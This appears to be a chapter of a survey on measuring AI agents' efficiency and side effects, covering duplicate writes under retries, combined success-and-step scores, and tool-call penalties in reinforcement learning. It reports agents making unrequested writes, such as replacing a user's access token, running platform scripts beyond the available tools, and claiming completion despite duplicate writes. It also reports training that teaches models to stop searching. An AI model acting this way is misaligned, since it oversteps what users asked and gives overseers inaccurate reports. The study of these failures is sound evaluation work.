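Terminal agents sent 2.7 times as many write requests, but Bechard and colleagues attribute the difference to retries. An agent that composes its own request may get a field name or a quotation mark wrong, receive an error and try again. Without the refused requests, the averages are about 2.3 and 1.2 per task.

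The tool-calling agents also solved only about half as many tasks, often because the catalogue had no tool for the job, and an agent that can't do the work has fewer changes to make. Per solved task, the terminal agents had about 3.0 accepted requests and the tool-calling agents about 3.3, so the tool-calling agents no longer appear more restrained.

Terminal agents and tool-calling agents both rarely made unneeded writes. Bechard and colleagues looked for duplicates in 200 runs in which the agent had to create one ServiceNow record. Terminal agents created a duplicate in two of these runs, and tool-calling agents in none. One of the two runs still passed because the check tested only whether a matching record existed. On tasks that required only information, where any write is unneeded, terminal agents sent a write in 9 of 465 runs and tool-calling agents in 2 of 466. In one of these tasks,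 the user wanted to read an access token for a news feed, and three of the four models tried to replace the token with a new one.

Counting requests can also understate what an agent changed. On 12 ServiceNow tasks, tool-calling agents worked around a missing tool by creating a script that runs on the platform's server, where it can do anything the agent's account permits. The audit covers requests and the platform's replies, not the final state, so it can't show everything such a script changed. It also leaves out agents that use a web browser, because a click that submits a form looks the same in the log as one that opens a menu.

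### Retries that repeat a completed action

A refused request is usually safe to send again, but a request that times out may already have taken effect. If a payment service charges a customer but its reply is lost, the agent receives only an error, and retrying charges the customer twice.

Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, simulated such faults with one model and two tasks. When faults were frequent, an agent that had to record an invoice passed 96% of its runs, but 76% of the runs contained a duplicate write. At least 72% of the runs therefore passed despite a duplicate. When the software checked whether the first attempt had worked before allowing another, the share of runs with a duplicate fell to 20% and every run passed. Each condition had only 25 runs. The prompt also told the first agent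 to retry without checking, so 76% isn't an estimate of how often models make duplicate writes without that instruction.

Sah and colleagues ran each of 12 business tasks in pairs, once normally and once with the reply lost after the write had taken effect. Two small Llama models succeeded in 83.5% of the normal runs. When a normal run succeeded, the paired run with the lost reply succeeded only 46.7% of the time, with any duplicate counting as a failure. Under a simple rule that resends a failed call up to three times, 53.3% of the faulty runs produced a duplicate. Newer models also produced duplicates under this rule, in 65.6% of faulty runs for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 51.3% for GLM-5.2. When the fault occurred before the write took effect, resending created no duplicates in any pair whose normal run had succeeded. The agent can't tell from the error message whether the write took effect,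 so it can't tell whether resending is safe.

When the reply to a write is lost, an agent can often find out whether the write succeeded by reading the state before it tries again. Li tested nine models in 25,930 runs with simulated services. The six strongest usually checked first, and after a lost reply they duplicated the write in only 0.5% of runs. This is far below the rates Sah and colleagues found, probably because Li's models could decide whether to retry and were told to perform each action exactly once.

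Checking fails when the first request is still on its way. The agent looks, finds nothing and sends the request again, and then both take effect. In this situation, the same six models created duplicates in 56% of runs. Li proves that no amount of checking can rule this out unless the agent knows the longest possible delay. Suppose a request has timed out. Either it will never take effect, or it will take effect after a delay $\delta$, and the agent's reads lag behind the true state by up to $\lambda$. If the agent always completes the task within time $T$ in the first case, it must resend the request by then. Whenever

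$$\delta > T + \lambda,$$

the second case looks identical up to that moment, so the agent resends there too and the write happens twice.

The usual remedy for duplicate writes is an idempotency key, a label that the agent attaches to a request. The service carries out at most one request with each key. When Li's services accepted keys on every write, agents attached them in 98% of runs with faults, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. Most of the remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first attempt without a key.

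Neither a task-success rate nor the agent's own report reveals these duplicates. In runs with faults, four models that Li compared in detail had task-success rates of almost 100%, but they succeeded without creating duplicates in 59% to 79% of runs. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

The agent doesn't always cause the extra writes. In one of Li's conditions, the network delivered a single request twice. The service carried out two writes, but the agent saw only a normal confirmation and its log contained one write. Eight of the nine models, from the strongest to nearly the weakest, had duplicate rates of 74% or 75% in this condition. Blaming the model for every extra write would penalize nearly all of them about equally for a network fault.

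## Scores that combine success and steps

Anyone who combines success and steps into one score has to decide how many extra steps another pass is worth. The answer differs between published scores and is usually left unstated. Agents A and B from the first section illustrate the effect of these differences, along with a third invented agent, C, which passes one of the ten tasks in 5 steps and gives up after one step on each of the other nine.

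| Score | What it measures | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | Share of tasks passed | 50% | 70% | 10% |
| Success weighted by path length | Passes, with less credit for longer ones | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Step ratio (lower is better) | Steps over reference length, passed tasks only | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Weighted efficiency score | Passes, with less credit for longer ones and a deduction for long failures | 0.38 | 0 | 0.096 |
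| Pass within reference length | Share of tasks passed in no more steps than the reference | 50% | 0% | 10% |
| Steps per pass (lower is better) | All steps over the number of passes | 11 | 25.7 | 14 |

Agent A beats Agent B on all five combined scores, although B passes more tasks. Agent C, which makes little attempt at the tasks, also beats B on four of the five.

### Success weighted by path length

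The oldest of these scores comes from robot navigation. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, wanted one main measure for agents that have to find a place or an object in a building. If $\ell_i$ is the shortest distance to the goal in run $i$, $d_i$ is the distance the agent travelled, and $p_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, then

$$\text{SPL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i\,\frac{\ell_i}{\max(d_i,\ell_i)} .$$

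An agent that always reaches the goal but takes routes twice as long as necessary scores 0.5, the same as an agent that takes the shortest route half the time and fails the other half. A delivery company would probably not consider these two equally good. The score is still widely used, and *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) calls it a key metric.

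Every failure scores zero, so the score doesn't distinguish an agent that stopped early from one that wandered for a long time. It also measures distance, not actions. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) points out that a robot can pause or turn on the spot without losing credit. Counting steps instead of metres fixes this for software agents, because a redundant look-up counts as a step. But a map gives the shortest route, whereas the reference solution to an office task may not be the shortest.

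*ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) adds that the score is stricter on short routes than on long ones. When length is counted in steps, one extra action lowers the credit for a 2-step task to 0.67, but lowers it only to 0.95 for a 20-step task. Averages from benchmarks with different task lengths are therefore not comparable.

Anderson and colleagues also required the agent to declare that it had finished, so that passing the goal by chance didn't count as success. The 2026 survey describes a related measure, the oracle success rate, which does count such runs. If it is much higher than the ordinary success rate, the agents often reach the goal but fail to stop there. For office agents, the gap would consist of runs that met every check at some point and then spoiled the result.

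### The step ratio over passed tasks

A tester who only wants to know how directly an agent works when it succeeds can leave the failures out. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, did this for Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. With $k_i$ for the agent's steps and $r_i$ for the steps a human annotator needed, the ratio is

$$E = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i:\,p_i=1}\frac{k_i}{r_i},$$

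where $P$ is the number of passes. OpenAI's Operator had the highest pass rate of the six agents, 61.3%, and took 2.6 times as many steps as the annotators. The others took about as many steps as the annotators. Xue and colleagues explain that Operator explores a website extensively, while the other agents commit to one approach and tend to get stuck.

This is the same calculation as the action overhead in the phone-app tests, and it has the same weakness, because each agent's average covers only the tasks that agent passed. Claude Computer Use 3.7 passed 90.4% of the easy tasks, and Operator passed 83.1%. On the 217 medium and hard tasks, the published rates work out to about 115 passes for Operator and about 94 for Claude. Some of Operator's extra steps may therefore come from tasks that Claude failed.

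The ratio also leaves out the steps in failed runs, which are a large part of the work. For Operator, Claude Computer Use 3.7 and one other agent, failed runs were nearly twice as long as passing ones.

### The weighted efficiency score

Abhyankar and colleagues designed a score that does count them. They first average $p_i r_i/k_i$ over all tasks, which is success weighted by path length without the cap for runs shorter than the reference. They then multiply the average by a factor for failed runs:

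$$\text{WES} = \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i\,\frac{r_i}{k_i}\right)\left(1-\frac{\bar{k}_{\text{fail}}}{L}\right).$$

Here $\bar{k}_{\text{fail}}$ is the average length of the failed runs and $L$ is the step limit. Agent A scores $0.5 \times (1 - 6/25) = 0.38$. Agent B's failed runs all reach the limit, so its second factor is zero and it scores 0 despite its seven passes.

The second factor doesn't include the number of failures. An agent could pass 99 of 100 tasks in exactly the reference number of steps, run to the limit on the last one, and score zero. The formula therefore doesn't support Abhyankar and colleagues' interpretation that a factor near zero is a sign that the agent fails most of its tasks.

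The score also depends on the stated limit, even when the limit doesn't affect the agent's behaviour. If the tester raises the limit to 50 steps and Agent B still stops at 25, the second factor becomes 0.5 and Agent B's score rises from 0 to 0.117. Abhyankar and colleagues used each agent's own limit, which ranged from 15 to 100 steps, because an agent with a higher limit may take more steps. As a result, an agent whose failures average 14 steps keeps 86% of its score under a limit of 100 but only 7% under a limit of 15.

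The score was applied to 16 desktop agents, none newer than 2025. The best, Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5, had a pass rate of 41.4% but a weighted score of 15.6%, or 9.6% when the human solution was counted in groups of actions. The top two agents kept their places, but the ranking of others changed considerably. One version of GPT-4o passed 10.9% of the tasks and scored 8.5%, just above InfantAgent, which passed 35.0% and scored 8.4%.

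Abhyankar and colleagues also state that the leading agents take 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary. These figures match 41.4 divided by 15.6 and by 9.6, so they include the deduction for failed runs and aren't ratios of steps. The same division gives Agent A a ratio of 1.3, although all its passes match the reference length.

### Passing within the human step count

For *ComponentBench*, Guan and colleagues report a score that involves no ratios. It counts a task only if the agent passes it in no more steps than a person took:

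$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i\,\mathbf{1}[k_i \le H_i], \qquad H_i = \max(\text{human steps}_i, 1).$$

The bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The score is easy to interpret because it is a pass rate with a separate step limit for each task. Gemini 3 Flash passed 95.2% of the tasks in the Browser-Use setup, but 56.1% within the human step count. Because one Browser-Use step can contain up to four actions, the 56.1% overstates how often the model succeeded with no more actions than a human.

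When allowed twice the human number of steps, Gemini 3 Flash passed 85.3% of tasks. Because the human solutions are so short, many of the tasks it lost had exceeded the strict limit by only a few steps. Under the strict version, such a run gets the same score as one that never succeeds.

The threshold can also change how models rank. In the Browser-Use setup, GPT-5.4 had the second-highest pass rate of six models but ranked fifth when only passes within the human step count were counted. When the models received the accessibility tree and took one action per step, it fell from third to last. It was still last when the limit was twice the human step count, so the strict cutoff doesn't explain its position. Guan and colleagues don't report how many of its extra steps were checks.

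### Steps per pass

Steps per pass is the only one of the five scores with a direct practical meaning: the average number of steps needed to get a success, including steps used in failed attempts. But it has no penalty for a failure beyond the steps used. It also gives every pass equal weight, so an agent can improve its score by abandoning hard tasks, which is how Agent C gets ahead of Agent B.

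In *Learning by Doing*, Chalef, Evans and colleagues (2026) report a version that counts tokens instead of steps. They tested a product from their own company, Zep. The product turns a strong model's successful runs into written procedures for weaker models attempting the same tasks. The procedures raised the weaker models' pass rates in all 26 comparisons across three benchmarks, mostly on tasks the strong model had already solved.

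On customer service tasks for a bank, tokens per pass fell in all eight comparisons, by 7% to 45%. On AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps and the runs are shorter, tokens per pass rose in seven of nine comparisons. GPT-6 Luna at low reasoning effort went from passing 68.5% of the AppWorld tasks to 87.3% but used 39% more tokens per pass, so a tester who looked only at tokens per pass would conclude that the procedures had made the model worse.

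The number of tokens used per additional pass is a more useful measure here. Based on the published figures, GPT-6 Luna's total token use rose by about 77%, and each additional pass took almost three times as many tokens as an average pass had before. The extra tokens may be worth using if a person would otherwise have to do the task, but not if the agent could simply try again.

### Ranking models by the quality of their passes

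In *AgentLens*, Sahoo and colleagues identified lucky passes with a quality score that compares a run with other passing solutions and checks whether the agent explored, edited and tested in a sensible order. The score doesn't include the number of steps. They ranked models by their average score over passing runs. The last column below is the product of the two published figures.

| Model | Pass rate | Quality of passes (0–100) | Product |
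|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.8% | 67.4 | 58.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 87.9% | 66.2 | 58.2 |
| GPT-4o | 34.9% | 63.4 | 22.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.9% | 59.2 | 25.4 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 45.9% | 58.3 | 26.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 56.7 | 43.8 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 64.6% | 56.1 | 36.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.9% | 54.7 | 32.8 |

No model has the same rank by pass rate and by quality, and the rank correlation between the two measures is only 0.24. GPT-4o is last by pass rate and third by quality. Its passes are rare, but they seem to be orderly by this measure. Sahoo and colleagues raise the possibility that it ranks third because it passes only easy tasks, where a tidy solution is more likely, but they found the same quality ranking on the 22 tasks that all eight models solved. GPT-4o also stayed third when they included its failed runs.

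Multiplying the two figures would hide nearly all of this. The products rank the models in the same order as the pass rate, except that the top two models swap places. The highest pass rate is 2.5 times the lowest, while the highest quality score is only 1.2 times the lowest, so the pass rate mostly determines the product. Any score that multiplies two measures has this problem when one varies much more than the other.

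### Accuracy and cost on two axes

A tester can instead keep the two measures separate, plot each agent's accuracy against its cost, and remove every agent that another one beats on both. The remaining agents form the Pareto frontier, a term from economics.

Agent A passes 50% of its tasks at an average of 5.5 steps per task, and Agent B passes 70% at 18 steps. Neither agent is better on both measures, so neither is eliminated. Over ten tasks, B takes 125 more steps than A and passes two more tasks, which is 62.5 extra steps per additional pass. A user can weigh those extra steps against the value of a finished task, which none of the combined scores allows.

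Agent C passes 10% of tasks at 1.4 steps per task. It uses the fewest steps, so neither A nor B beats it on both measures. However, a user could beat C on both by running Agent A on a randomly chosen quarter of the tasks and skipping the rest, which would give a 12.5% pass rate at under 1.4 steps per task. For this reason, testers usually draw the frontier as an outward-bulging line that includes such mixtures, and C falls below it.

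*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) argues for comparing language-model agents this way. Its main argument is that developers can raise accuracy by spending more, so a ranking by accuracy alone would favor whoever spent the most. An agent that can test its own answers can keep trying until one works. The paper cites AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, whose accuracy rose from nearly zero to over 15% with 1,000 attempts per problem and to over 30% with a million.

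Kapoor and colleagues compared three elaborate published agents with simple baselines on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. One baseline called the same model up to five times, with slightly more randomness each time, until the code passed the example tests. None of the elaborate agents was significantly more accurate than this baseline. Two cost over 50% more, and the third over 50 times as much. The planning and reflection built into those agents had no demonstrated benefit on these easy problems, though Kapoor and colleagues allow that such techniques might help on harder ones.

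Much of the same team later applied the method in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026), running nine models from 2025 on nine benchmarks, with 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. On average, fewer than a third of the models were on the frontier for a given benchmark. The most expensive model was on the frontier for only one benchmark. Two combinations of model and harness differed by two percentage points in accuracy, but one cost $171 to test and the other $1,577.

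Being on the frontier is by itself a weak reason to choose a model. Gemini 2.0 Flash was on it in seven of the nine benchmarks, more than any other model, largely because it was cheap, but a user who needs high accuracy might still have no use for it. The accuracy axis also doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure. The leaderboard team notes that on web benchmarks, an agent that declines to answer scores zero, and so does one that leaks a user's credit card details.

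The choice of cost measure can also change the frontier. Claude Opus 4.1 was on it in three of eight benchmarks when the team measured cost in tokens, but in only one when they used dollars. Prices also change quickly. OpenAI's o3, for example, fell in price by 80% after its release. *AI Agents That Matter* recommends dollars for people choosing a product and more stable measures for researchers comparing methods. A step count is stable in this sense, but it gives a buyer only a rough idea of cost because steps differ so much in price and duration.

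Plotting score against the median number of steps would narrow the ExpertCrowd-SWE results to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, because Astra has a higher score and a lower median number of steps than each of the other five models. Choosing between them depends on whether 3.6 points, which may be due to chance, are worth nearly five times as many steps.

### When the step count becomes a training target

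The flaws in a combined score matter more when developers train models on it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program gives each attempt a reward, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. If the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct, extra tool calls don't lower the reward. Subtracting a small penalty for each call discourages extra calls, but it can also teach the model to stop trying.

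Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer, minus 0.05 for each call. On a hard question, six calls give the model a 20% chance of a correct answer, so its expected reward is $0.2 - 0.3 = -0.1$. It would do better to give a wrong answer immediately, with no calls, for a reward of zero. The weighted efficiency score would create a similar incentive to give up early, because it rewards short failures.

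Ye and colleagues observed such a collapse while training a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters. They used their own implementation of an earlier method, OTC-PO, which compares the number of calls in each attempt with the fewest calls in any correct attempt at the same question. The standard therefore tightens as the model makes fewer calls. After 300 training steps, the model made 0.01 calls per attempt. Such a collapse is hard to reverse because training compares attempts with one another, and when none of them makes a call, there is no attempt with calls to compare with the rest. Models with 4 and 9 billion parameters didn't collapse.

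Their own method, CARE-PO, multiplies success by efficiency and charges for missing evidence. Before training, a judge model estimates for each question a reference budget $B$, the number of calls it should need, and lists the evidence that a run should find. The reward is

$$R = \big[c + (1-c)\,b\,V\big]\times\big[1 + 0.5\tanh\!\big(\gamma(1-u)\big)\big],$$

$$u = \frac{S + D}{B} + (1 - V).$$

Here $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $V$ is the share of the listed evidence that the run found, $S$ is the number of calls, and $D$ is the number of those calls that repeat an earlier one. The constant $b$ limits the credit for wrong answers, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly extra calls affect the reward. The function $\tanh$ rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so the second bracket stays between 0.5 and 1.5.

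The next table gives the rewards for a question with a budget of four calls, using $\gamma = 1$ and an illustrative value of $b = 0.3$.

| Run | $u$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 2 calls, all evidence | 0.5 | 1.23 |
| Correct, 4 calls, all evidence | 1 | 1.00 |
| Correct, no calls, no evidence | 1 | 1.00 |
| Correct, 8 calls with 2 repeats, all evidence | 2.5 | 0.55 |
| Wrong, 8 calls with no repeats, half the evidence | 2.5 | 0.08 |
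| Wrong, no calls, no evidence | 1 | 0 |

Ye and colleagues keep $b$ below one third, so a wrong answer always scores lower than a correct one, however few calls it took. This removes the main fault of the simple penalty. But a correct guess with no calls still scores as high as a careful run that uses its whole budget, so a model that often guesses correctly still gets some incentive to skip the search.

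As a second safeguard, they add one successful run from the training data to each group of attempts. If most of the model's own attempts fail, this run scores above the group average, and training moves the model back towards searching. They also train with a "low" or "high" effort tag in the prompt, and the penalty for each call is larger under the low tag. This lets a user choose between two settings of the same model.

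These are the results on the 165 GAIA questions, averaged over three runs:

| Model size | Untrained | OTC-PO | CARE-PO, low effort | CARE-PO, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 27.5%, 8.3 calls | 28.1%, 4.1 | 31.9%, 5.0 | 31.9%, 7.6 |
| 9 billion | 40.2%, 8.3 calls | 40.6%, 5.0 | 39.8%, 3.4 | 43.8%, 4.4 |
| 27 billion | 51.3%, 10.7 calls | 52.1%, 5.6 | 57.4%, 5.2 | 54.7%, 6.1 |

The OTC-PO figures for the 27-billion-parameter model come from a version saved before the collapse. CARE-PO reduced the number of calls at every size and raised the success rate in five of its six settings. The tags didn't always work as intended, since high effort raised the success rate above low effort only at 9 billion parameters. At 4 billion it made no difference, and at 27 billion low effort had the higher rate.

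When Ye and colleagues simply stated a call budget in the prompt of the 9-billion-parameter model, its success rate fell to 35.4% and it made slightly more calls than before.

Ye and colleagues also report their own combined score, the success rate multiplied by the unused share of the 20-call limit. It has the same weakness as the weighted efficiency score. Under a limit of 25 steps, Agent A scores 0.39 and Agent B scores 0.20. If the limit rises to 50 and neither agent changes its behaviour, B leads by 0.448 to 0.445. Ye and colleagues sensibly base their main conclusions on the success rate and the number of calls separately.

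The results were less favourable on four other sets of questions, most of which need only two facts. The success rate of the 27-billion-parameter model didn't change significantly. The 4-billion-parameter model kept its success rate at low effort and improved on three of the four sets at high effort. The 9-billion-parameter model lost accuracy on all four sets at both settings. It had cut its calls the most, to 23% of the original number at low effort, compared with 35% for the largest model and 48% for the smallest. When a question needs few facts, the agent can cut fewer calls before it starts to miss facts it needs.

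Even on GAIA, the judge model classed 21% of the calls that the 9-billion-parameter model stopped making at low effort as necessary, 58% as repeats and 20% as uninformative. More than half of the total reduction came from runs that had previously used all 20 calls, and most of those runs had failed. The model still made 57.5% fewer calls on the 37 questions that it answered correctly in every run before and after training.

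The effect of the penalty for missing evidence is less clear. When Ye and colleagues removed it from the calculation of $u$ for the 9-billion-parameter model, the success rate hardly changed (39.6% against 39.8%), but the average number of calls rose from 3.4 to 4.0. The penalty therefore seems to shorten unsuccessful searches more than it improves answers. They didn't repeat this test with the 27-billion-parameter model, the only one that had collapsed under OTC-PO, so they can't say whether the penalty, the added successful run or the fixed budget prevented a collapse there.
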